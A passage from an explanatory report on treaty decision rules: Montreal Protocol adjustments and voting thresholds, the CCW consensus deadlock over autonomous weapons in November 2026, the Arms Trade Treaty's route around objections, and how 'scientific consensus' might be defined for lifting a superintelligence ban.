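| WTO panel report | The complaining government, by asking for a panel | 60 days | All members, including the winner, or an appeal | The winner, unless the loser appeals |
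| Iran sanctions | A state taking part in the deal | 30 days | Nine Council votes and no veto | Those who want sanctions |
| Removal from the list | The Ombudsperson, after a request from a listed person | 60 days | All 15 committee members, or referral to the Council | The listed person, unless a member refers the case |
| Seabed application | The expert commission, after an application | Normally 60 days | Two thirds of votes and a majority in each chamber | The applicant |

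The right to start the process needs the most careful drafting. Parties to a trade dispute seldom have reason to argue about who may ask for a panel. In the Iran case, governments disagreed in 2020 and again in 2025 about who could start the process, because the resolution did not settle whether a government lost that right by leaving the deal or breaking it. Giving the right to an independent official or commission avoids some of these disputes, but then governments have a reason to fight over who holds the post, as they have fought over appointments to the Appellate Body. An official can also keep a measure from being used by declining to recommend it.

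A reversed rule can't make a government stay in the arrangement. Paragraph 13 of Resolution 2231 records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. That made the threat of sanctions more useful than their return. Before 28 August 2025, the Europeans offered Iran a delay in exchange for access for inspectors. Once the sanctions were back, they had less to offer, and any relief needed the agreement of every permanent member.

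## How does the Montreal Protocol bind countries that vote no?

If enough parties to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer vote to speed up a cut, the faster timetable binds every party, including those that voted against it. The treaty allows no opt-out from this kind of decision, whereas a government that loses a vote on a shipping rule or a whaling limit can usually exempt itself by objecting in time.

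Governments adopted the Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation in the upper atmosphere. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Every country has since joined, and the 198 parties (197 states and the EU) have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

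### The steps in Article 2(9)

The binding decisions are adjustments, which change the controls on substances that the treaty already lists. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) contains the original text of Article 2(9), which sets out the procedure:

1. The parties assess the existing controls, at least every four years from 1990, using reports from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts.
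2. A party proposes an adjustment based on the assessment. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus".
4. If all efforts fail, they vote "as a last resort".
5. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies all parties of the result.
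6. Six months after that notice, the adjustment binds every party, unless the decision sets another date.

The 1997 meeting ended on 17 September, and its adjustments took effect on 5 June 1998, according to a copy of the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997). Governments could not exempt themselves in those months. Unlike tacit acceptance at the IMO, Article 2(9) gives them no way to object, and Article 18 bars reservations to the Protocol.

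An adjustment can change how much of a listed substance parties may produce or consume, and by when. It can also change a substance's ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone damage a kilogram does relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Under the treaty, parties multiply the quantity of each substance by its potential before adding up a group, so a tonne of halon-1301, with a potential of 10, counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

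### Who could block an adjustment?

In 1987, an adjustment that went to a vote needed the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled substances. The second condition let large consumers veto an adjustment if they acted together.

The consumption requirement also gave weight to governments that did not vote. Suppose the treaty had 30 parties, of which 24 voted for a cut, three voted against and three stayed away. The cut would have far more than two thirds of the votes, but it would fail if the other six parties accounted for 55 per cent of consumption. The three absent governments would then have helped to defeat it.

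Under this condition, a country that stopped using CFCs would have lost its share of consumption, leaving more of the veto to countries that still used them. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, so they would eventually have held most of the veto.

In June 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990) shows the new condition. An adjustment still needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, but it also needs a majority of the developing parties voting and a majority of the developed parties voting. (The treaty's term for the first group is parties operating under Article 5(1), which covers developing countries with low consumption per person.)

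If 100 developing and 50 developed parties vote, a proposal needs at least 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing parties and 26 from developed parties.

| Developing parties in favour | Developed parties in favour | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 125 | Fails, one developed party short |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | Fails, one developing party short |
| 60 | 39 | 99 | Fails, one vote short of two thirds |
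| 74 | 26 | 100 | Passes, and binds the 50 that voted no |

In a vote of 50 developed and 100 developing parties, an adjustment can be blocked by 25 developed parties, a sixth of those voting, or by 50 developing parties. Opponents from both groups who reach neither number need 51 votes in total. The protocol's actual membership also includes about 50 developed parties. All 27 EU members are in that group, so they could defeat an adjustment by voting together, but the United States could not do so alone.

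Under the new condition, staying away or abstaining no longer counts against a proposal.

### What a vote can't change

Parties can add substances to the Protocol only by amendment, not by adjustment. Article 2(10) requires them to follow the procedure in the Vienna Convention, the 1985 treaty to which the Protocol belongs. An amendment binds only the parties that ratify it.

Article 2(10)(b) of the original text was less clear on this point. It said that a decision to add a substance would "become effective" once two thirds of the parties present and voting had accepted it. A government could have read this as letting a vote bring new chemicals under control for all parties. The London Amendment deleted the sentence.

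| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Limits, dates and ozone-depleting potentials for listed substances | Anything in the treaty, including the list and the voting rule |
| Votes needed if consensus fails | Two thirds of those voting, with a majority in each group | Two thirds of those voting |
| When it takes effect | Normally six months after notice | After enough parties ratify, which was 20 for the amendments of 1990 and 1992 |
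| Whom it binds | All parties | Parties that ratify it |

An amendment is slightly easier to adopt than an adjustment, but each government decides whether to accept it. The parties used both at their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), that meeting's adjustments would bind all parties from 22 September 1993. By the end of July 1993, only 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment, which was already three years old. That amendment changed the voting rule for adjustments, so for some years parties had accepted different rules. Every party has since ratified it.

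The largest recent change also needed an amendment. Many manufacturers had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Because HFCs weren't on the treaty's list, no majority could limit them by adjustment. In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the list and set a timetable for reducing them.

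In 2009, small island states proposed controlling HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made their own proposal. A group of countries that included India and Saudi Arabia refused for years to open formal negotiations, which began only after a meeting in November 2015. Supporters could have tried to pass an amendment with a two-thirds vote, but they would have gained little because opponents could have declined to ratify it.

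Ten years after the Kigali Amendment was adopted, 176 of the 198 parties have ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The other 22 include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Iran told a meeting in November 2026 that American and Israeli attacks on its infrastructure had delayed ratification, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026). The parties have adopted decisions on the status of ratification at nearly every annual meeting since 1991, but they don't need to do so for adjustments.

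A government that stays out of an amendment still faces trade restrictions. Under the London Amendment, a state that has not agreed to the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance, and parties must ban trade in it with non-parties. For HFCs, the trade ban starts in 2033. The parties that have ratified the Kigali Amendment can also tighten its limits by adjustment, although the new limits probably could not bind a country that had never accepted any.

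### Defaults that favoured the cuts

If the parties fail to agree on an adjustment, the existing timetable continues. Other provisions of the treaty made cuts automatic unless the parties agreed to stop them.

The 1987 text required parties to cut CFC consumption to 80 per cent of its 1986 level from July 1993, and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Under Article 2(4) the second cut applied "unless the Parties decide otherwise". Stopping it would have needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption. Countries that accounted for just over a third of consumption could therefore have kept the cut in place, even if every other party wanted to stop it.

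An earlier draft from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, would have made the cut easier to stop. Opponents would still have needed two thirds of the parties, but those parties would have had to represent only half of global consumption. The draft also required opponents to stop the cut within four years of the treaty's entry into force, a deadline the final text left out.

Nobody tested the clause, because in 1990 the parties agreed to end developed countries' CFC consumption by 2000 and no longer had to decide whether to keep a 50 per cent cut.

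The phase-outs also made a full ban the default. The limit for CFCs and several other substances is zero, except for production or consumption needed for uses that the parties agree are "essential". Methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting, has a similar exemption for uses that the parties agree are "critical". Farmers and manufacturers who want an exemption need the parties to approve it, so if the parties deadlock, the ban remains complete.

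The parties reached such a deadlock in November 2003. According to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the United States had asked for about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for sixteen uses in 2005, the first year of the ban in developed countries. The parties could not agree on the exemptions and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004. If that meeting had also failed, American growers could have used only existing stocks.

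The meeting approved 8,942 tonnes, about nine tenths of the request. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from stocks. Without an agreement the ban would have stood, but governments that wanted a stricter ban still conceded most of what the United States wanted. They may have feared that the United States would ignore a refusal or become harder to work with on other parts of the treaty.

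### Have the parties ever voted?

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings:

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons to end by 2000 in developed countries, in place of a 50 per cent cut and a freeze |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Developed countries' end dates brought forward to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform |
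| Vienna, 1995 | Lower limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early substitute for CFCs that does less harm to ozone; a 2010 end date for methyl bromide in developed countries |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide to end by 2005 in developed countries and 2015 in developing ones |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on what developed countries could still produce to meet developing countries' basic needs |
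| Montreal, 2007 | Faster cuts in HCFCs, with developing countries due to remove 97.5 per cent by 2030 |
| Quito, 2018 | More permitted uses for the small amounts of HCFCs still allowed |

As far as the published record goes, the parties adopted all of these by consensus and have never voted on an adjustment.

A single adjustment can tighten limits sharply, as the changes to methyl bromide show. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) would have allowed developed countries to consume half as much in 2005 as they had in 1991. Two years later, the parties reduced that to zero, apart from critical uses. Similarly, developed countries had been allowed to keep producing some CFCs for developing countries after ending their own use. *Protocol van Montreal betreffende stoffen die de ozonlaag afbreken* (1987), in a later consolidated text, required this production to fall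 to 80 per cent of its 1995–1997 average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010.

The Quito adjustment loosened a control on HCFCs. After 2020, developed countries could still use up to 0.5 per cent of their baseline each year, but only to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. The adjustment extended the permitted uses to servicing existing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and certain medical sprays for treating burns, without raising the total. The other adjustments mostly tightened limits or brought dates forward, though some made technical changes. In 1995, for instance, the parties lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6. This made little difference to the cuts, because each country's limit was a percentage of its baseline, which fell in the same proportion.

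In principle, parties could use an adjustment to bring CFCs back, since Article 2(9) does not limit adjustments to reductions. This would take the same majorities as a cut, so 25 developed parties in the example above could keep the ban in place. The equal threshold again protects whichever side won last, which under the Protocol has nearly always been the side that wanted stricter controls.

It is hard to tell how much the unused vote contributed to this record. A government that expects to be outvoted and bound by the result has good reason to negotiate a longer timetable or more money instead of holding out. WTO members also have a right to vote that they do not use, and there a lone objector often blocks a decision. But a party to the Montreal Protocol knows the others could bind it on this subject without amending the treaty. However, most adjustments came when industry already had substitutes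 and few governments had strong reasons to object, so consensus might have been enough without the threat of a vote.

The latest meeting, in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, adopted 22 decisions, and the Ozone Secretariat's summary mentions no adjustments. The parties adopted no decision on new atmospheric monitoring stations because they could not agree on the arrangements. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade and on better licensing, and will return to these in 2027. They encouraged countries to share data voluntarily on HFC-23, a greenhouse gas whose measured emissions exceed what governments report. The existing rules stayed in place in all three cases.

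### How far does "binding" go?

A party that objects to an adjustment can leave the treaty. Developed countries may give notice of withdrawal once the Protocol has been in force for them for four years. Developing countries may do so once they have been bound by the original control measures for four years. Withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice.

An adjustment normally takes effect six months after governments are notified of it, so it would bind an outvoted government before that government could withdraw. But many adjustments set cuts several years ahead. A country that disliked the 1992 decision to end CFC consumption by 1996 would have had time to withdraw before that limit applied.

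A country that left the treaty, however, would face the trade bans on non-parties, so it could neither buy the controlled chemicals from parties nor sell to them. It would also lose any funding it received under the treaty. No party has withdrawn.

An adjustment binds a government under international law, but whether a court will enforce it against that government depends on national law. In the United States, Congress wrote the Protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990 and defined it to include adjustments that the parties adopt. American regulators therefore have to follow adjustments even without a new treaty vote in the Senate.

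After the 1997 adjustment on methyl bromide, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to end production on a schedule "not more stringent than" the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later brought the phase-out date forward, the new date would have bound the United States internationally, but this provision would have barred the EPA from enforcing it.

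The parties' other decisions have a weaker status in American law, as a case over methyl bromide showed. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA over its rule for critical uses in 2005. The parties had decided that countries should allow new production only if existing stocks were insufficient. The EPA allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although the record suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the whole exemption. It also let other users draw on those stocks and would not disclose their size. An expert for the NRDC estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

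The D.C. Circuit ruled against the NRDC on 29 August 2006. It held that the parties' decisions on exemptions were "not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. Judge Raymond Randolph gave several reasons:

- Treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or let it amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent.
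- Nothing in the Protocol suggested that these decisions would bind national courts. On exemptions, it contained only an "agreement to agree".
- The other parties met again after the EPA issued its rule, but did not start the treaty's procedure for dealing with violations or tell the United States to change its approach.

Randolph compared the decisions to a treaty on saving fuel under which officials later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. He argued that nobody would say the speed limit changed American law. In his view, countries would have to enforce such agreements by negotiating with one another.

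Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the ruling was narrow. He wrote that the disputed decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting its words, so the case did not settle whether American courts must follow the rulings of an international tribunal.

The ruling did not concern adjustments. Both sides accepted that the decisions on exemptions were not adjustments, which Congress had included in its definition of the Protocol. But Randolph's constitutional worry might apply to adjustments with more force, since an adjustment could in theory pass over American opposition and then become enforceable in American courts. A supporter of the current arrangement could answer that Congress knew about the procedure when it wrote the definition and can change the law whenever it likes, as it did for methyl bromide. Some lawyers took the constitutional argument very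 seriously. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, noted how much attention the argument was receiving and asked whether decisions like those on exemptions are only political commitments.

Under the London Amendment, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it can't meet its obligations because it has not received enough money or technology. The other parties then cannot start the violation procedure against it until they have met to consider the problem.

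### Why did governments accept the rule?

The treaty limited what a vote could do to countries that voted no. A government that joined in 1987 knew which CFCs and halons the treaty listed, and that the preamble gave their elimination as the parties' ultimate aim. At worst, a vote could bring that elimination forward, but it could not extend the treaty to another industry. A similar rule for AI might allow that if the treaty defined its subject loosely. The voting condition also ensured that neither developed nor developing countries could be outvoted as a group.

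Governments also had reason to expect that they could comply, because chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs and some producers stood to profit from selling them. By contrast, farmers lacked an equally good replacement for methyl bromide. The parties still adopted a phase-out, but they granted large exemptions, Congress limited how strict American rules could be, and the dispute over enforcement went to court.

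Funding made a great difference to developing countries. China and India, which both had huge populations and a growing demand for refrigerators, had not signed or joined the Protocol by the end of 1989. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. It also added a sentence to the Protocol acknowledging that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on this support. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

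The Montreal Protocol's funding for developing countries is under strain. At the Kigali meeting, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The fund had a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and KT Press reports estimates that it needs $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the new period. If developing countries conclude that the agreed money is too little, a treaty clause allows them to say so, and they have enough votes to block further adjustments.

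Enforcement was also easier because only a few companies made the chemicals. Governments could regulate a small number of factories and importers instead of inspecting everyone who owned a refrigerator. In the methyl bromide case, the industry group that joined the lawsuit on the EPA's side represented every producer and importer in the United States, according to its law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding. Having so few companies also made it easier for the industry to organise against the controls, but they all had to deal with the same regulators.

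Finally, the trade bans made it risky to stay out of the Protocol. A country without its own factories would have had trouble buying CFCs once the exporters had joined, and a country with factories would have lost customers. Each new member added to this pressure, so a government deciding in the 1990s had fewer alternatives than one deciding in 1987. By then, the possibility of being outvoted probably seemed less serious than losing access to the market.

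## What happens when limits on AI weapons need consensus to begin?

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol can bind a government that voted against it because that government has already joined the treaty. Governments that want limits on AI weapons do not yet have a treaty that sets them. For more than a decade they have been trying to begin negotiations in a forum where one objection is enough to stop talks from starting.

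The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties, and separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. The parties decide by objection-based consensus and do not vote when it fails.

They disagree about lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target does not count as one, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

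### Why deadlock suits the objectors

If the parties decide nothing, no protocol specifically restricts autonomous weapons. Armies must still obey humanitarian law, the general law of war, which requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Several governments argue that this law is enough. They already have what they want, while their opponents need consensus on the agenda, then on a mandate for talks, then on a text, and finally on making that text legally binding.

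A protocol could not bind a government that rejected it, because Article 4 of the convention lets each party choose which protocols to accept. The United States joined in 1995 but did not accept the protocol on incendiary weapons until 2009. An objector can therefore stay free of new rules without using its veto, but the veto also lets it stop other governments from making rules under the convention that might embarrass it or persuade its allies to stop buying its weapons. India used its veto on the WTO investment agreement in the same way.

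### The conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference every five years. The 2021 conference failed to open negotiations. At the time, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, republished a campaign statement accusing a minority that included the United States and Russia of holding the majority "hostage". The next conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, a day longer than planned.

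Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, Mother Jones reports, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States offered a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

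On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the EU and civil society groups, take part in the debate, and the formal proceedings stopped before noon. For much of the week, delegates could only talk informally, behind closed doors. On the Thursday, Russian delegates repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some of them to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The parties never reviewed how governments were carrying out the convention, which was the conference's basic task.

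Russia had raised procedural objections before. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for that year's meeting unless the others restricted observers. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. A procedural objection is easy to make because the objector does not have to defend autonomous weapons, and it holds up everything on the agenda at once.

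The talks ran past their Friday deadline, and delegates moved to a smaller room upstairs because technicians needed the hall for the world chess championship's opening ceremony. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes delegates crowding round Russia's representative during one break and 15 of them later conferring on a staircase. The delegates agreed on a mandate shortly before five in the morning.

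Under the mandate, a group of governmental experts has two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said that the parties would decide at the end whether the text was binding, non-binding or a mixture, as Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that the mandate does not mention negotiations but said that the work would require them. By 2028 the parties could have a non-binding text, or no text if one of them objects.

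It is hard to tell how many governments would have blocked a stronger mandate, because once Russia had objected, any other government that privately disliked the idea of a treaty could let Russia take the blame. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent". Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report, describes the Russians as obstructing on purpose and the Americans as looking for a compromise. It lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, but also counts European and NATO countries among those open to a new protocol.

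### Blocking a decision and weakening it

In the end Russia did not block the mandate, but consented to a weaker one. If it had blocked every version, the experts would have had no mandate at all. By holding out, it helped to produce a decision that was much closer to its own position. The proposals became weaker in stages:

| Proposal | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Seven countries, October 2026 | Negotiate for 25 days and produce a draft protocol in 2027 |
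| Schialer, 23 October | Negotiate for 30 days over two years and produce a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Late draft seen by AFP | Negotiate a framework protocol that mainly restates existing humanitarian law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Adopted, 21 November | Elaborate an instrument by consensus within two years, and settle later whether it will be binding |

The conference was supposed to build on a list of possible elements of an instrument, which had been through the same process. The experts' Dutch chair had been revising it since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the list was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium warned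 the others against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

At the last session, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text. They removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, relaying the Washington Post, adds that the final text dropped references to ethics, the design and development of the weapons, and whether people can predict and explain what the weapons do. The text still recognises that human control and judgment are necessary to obey humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". The experts adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

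Weakening a text can serve an objector better than blocking it. A refusal in November would have given the majority a good reason to take the subject elsewhere, but a weak mandate may keep them in Geneva until 2028. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots made this complaint about the previous mandate in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, arguing that the mandate was long in order to keep the issue from developing in the UN General Assembly, where no government has a veto.

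The majority had its own reason to settle, because the experts' mandate was running out and their talks would have stopped without a new one. Meyer told journalists that delegates could not "leave the table with empty hands". Each mandate has also gone slightly further than the one before. In 2021 the experts were asked to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reprinted in United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they were asked to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and their task now is to write the instrument.

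### How the Arms Trade Treaty got past three objections

On 28 March 2013, the last day of the UN conference that wrote the Arms Trade Treaty, Iran, Syria and North Korea blocked its adoption. The treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons, and the conference could adopt it only by consensus. Nearly all the other governments wanted the treaty, and they adopted it within days.

Mexico proposed adopting the text anyway, arguing that the UN had no established definition of consensus and that the overwhelming majority was ready to adopt it. Nigeria, Japan, Costa Rica, Chile and Colombia supported the proposal. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* reports that Russia called it "a manipulation of consensus". The president then said that, in his understanding, one state could block consensus, and he ruled that none existed.

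Mexico had itself set a precedent in 2010, when its foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, presided over climate talks in Cancún and declared consensus over Bolivia's express objection. At two earlier climate meetings, the chair had brought down the gavel while oil-exporting countries were still asking to speak. DIPublico considers it an abuse of office to deny states the floor in this way.

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty took the finished text to the General Assembly, where a state can force a vote but cannot veto the result. On 2 April 2013 the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Even under a two-thirds rule, opponents would have needed 53 of the 157 votes cast to block it.

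The conference had already written a complete treaty, which helped because the Assembly only had to accept or reject it. The governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have a list of elements but no treaty text. They could also avoid both forums and negotiate among themselves, as a group of governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. The reason, according to the Guardian report that Antena 3 relays, is that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This is slightly too harsh, because the parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. However, they last banned a kind of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995.

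### The Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and includes every member state. In 2023 it approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. That resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. In 2025, 156 states voted for another resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules.

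Support in 2026 was almost the same as in 2023, although the resolution was far more demanding. Belarus and Russia voted no both times. India, Mali and Niger joined them in 2023, and Israel, North Korea and the United States did in 2026. The United States had neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained. China abstained both times.

If the same 168 governments voted yes or no on a treaty, opponents would need 57 votes to stop it under a two-thirds rule and 84 under a simple majority. In Geneva, where decisions need consensus, one objection is enough. But a resolution calling for negotiations does not oblige any government to attend, and voting for one is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon.

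### What would a treaty bind without the main producers?

The Arms Trade Treaty had 118 parties on 24 August 2026, according to the Arms Trade Treaty (2026) conference report, fewer than the 154 states that voted to adopt it. Another 25 states have signed but not ratified it, including the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, which voted for the treaty but announced in July 2019 that it would not join. Russia never signed. China abstained from the 2013 vote but joined in 2020, and large European exporters such as France and Germany are also parties.

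The gap left by states that don't join can matter more when a treaty bans a weapon outright. Russia and Ukraine have not joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both have used these weapons in their current war. The United States, which is also outside the treaty, supplied some of Ukraine's. In 2017 a UN conference voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

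How useful a treaty on autonomous weapons would be without the military powers depends on who else can make the weapons. It would change little on the battlefield if only a few large countries could make them and those countries stayed out. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told the American broadcaster NPR that individuals, armed groups and criminals can easily buy or even build such weapons. A treaty among 150 governments could require each to outlaw production and sale at home, and those laws would apply to some of these makers.

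Staying in the CCW would not bind the producers either, since they could decline to accept a protocol. The hope is that governments are more likely to accept rules they helped to write, but the United States helped to write the Arms Trade Treaty and never became a party to it.

### Staying with consensus or leaving it

Officials who run the Geneva process defend it by pointing out that the main military powers take part. Thöni noted that the convention's 128 parties include all five permanent members of the Security Council. Nakamitsu said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Russia complained in 2023 that the Assembly's resolution was meant to undermine the expert group. The complaint is self-interested, because Russia has a veto in Geneva and none in the Assembly, but a second forum could draw diplomats and attention away from the first.

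DIPublico makes a more general case for consensus. A body that could override some objections would have to settle how many. A fixed number would amount to a voting rule. Without a fixed number, an objection from a great power would probably count for more than one from a small state. In 2013, after three smaller governments had objected, the conference's president said he took it that Russia was blocking consensus. DIPublico also argues that negotiators who can't ignore anyone try harder to write a text everyone can accept. It still favours a back-up vote for when consensus fails, as at the conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention, where a two-thirds majority could adopt the text.

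Campaigners for a treaty answer that consensus in the CCW favours governments that do not want a text. Reaching Critical Will argued in its *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* that governments intent on building these weapons could use the forum to "endlessly prevent real action", and that work would have to continue elsewhere. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots did not ask states to leave the CCW before the November conference. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they criticised states for "weaponizing" consensus but called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol within the CCW.

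The campaigners' main concern is time. Amnesty's Carolyn Horn wants rules before these weapons "become entrenched in military practice", after which armies would have more to give up. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that governments can agree treaties in 15 months. The cluster munitions talks took that long, from February 2007 to May 2008, although several of the largest military powers stayed away.

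Governments could also use both forums, drafting in Geneva for the next two years and, if a country blocks the result in 2028, taking the text to the Assembly as in 2013. The prospect of a vote might make Russia and the United States more willing to compromise. But by then the draft would probably contain many concessions to both countries. Supporters would have to decide whether to restore the deleted rules before voting or leave them out in the hope that the military powers would still join.

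## What would count as scientific consensus and public support for lifting a ban?

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep a ban in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in", but scientists and the public have no defined membership, chair or procedure for objecting, as governments negotiating in Geneva do. Treaty drafters who adopted these conditions would have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, how many must agree and how to treat people who don't answer.

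Suppose a treaty body asks 100 scientists whether developers can now build superintelligence safely. Eighty say yes, three say no and 17 take no position. If consensus means that nobody raises a serious objection, the three who say no can keep the ban in place. If it means that two thirds of all the scientists say yes, the first condition for lifting the ban is met. Now suppose that 55 say yes, three say no and 42 take no position. The ban stays under both definitions, although the scientists who take a position favour lifting it by about 18 to one.

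### How expert bodies define agreement

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The leaders of an ISO committee judge whether opposition meets that description. They must try to resolve it but do not have to satisfy the objector. When national standards bodies later vote on a draft, ISO does not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical reasons. Under this definition, three isolated scientists probably could not keep a ban in place, but most AI safety researchers acting together probably could.

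The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has no formal members and so cannot count votes. It uses "rough consensus" instead, as *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains. The chair of a working group asks whether the group has considered each objection and answered it on technical grounds. If 100 people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until someone addresses the warning. The objection still counts if the person who raised it stops pursuing it, whereas a WTO member that stops objecting lets the decision through.

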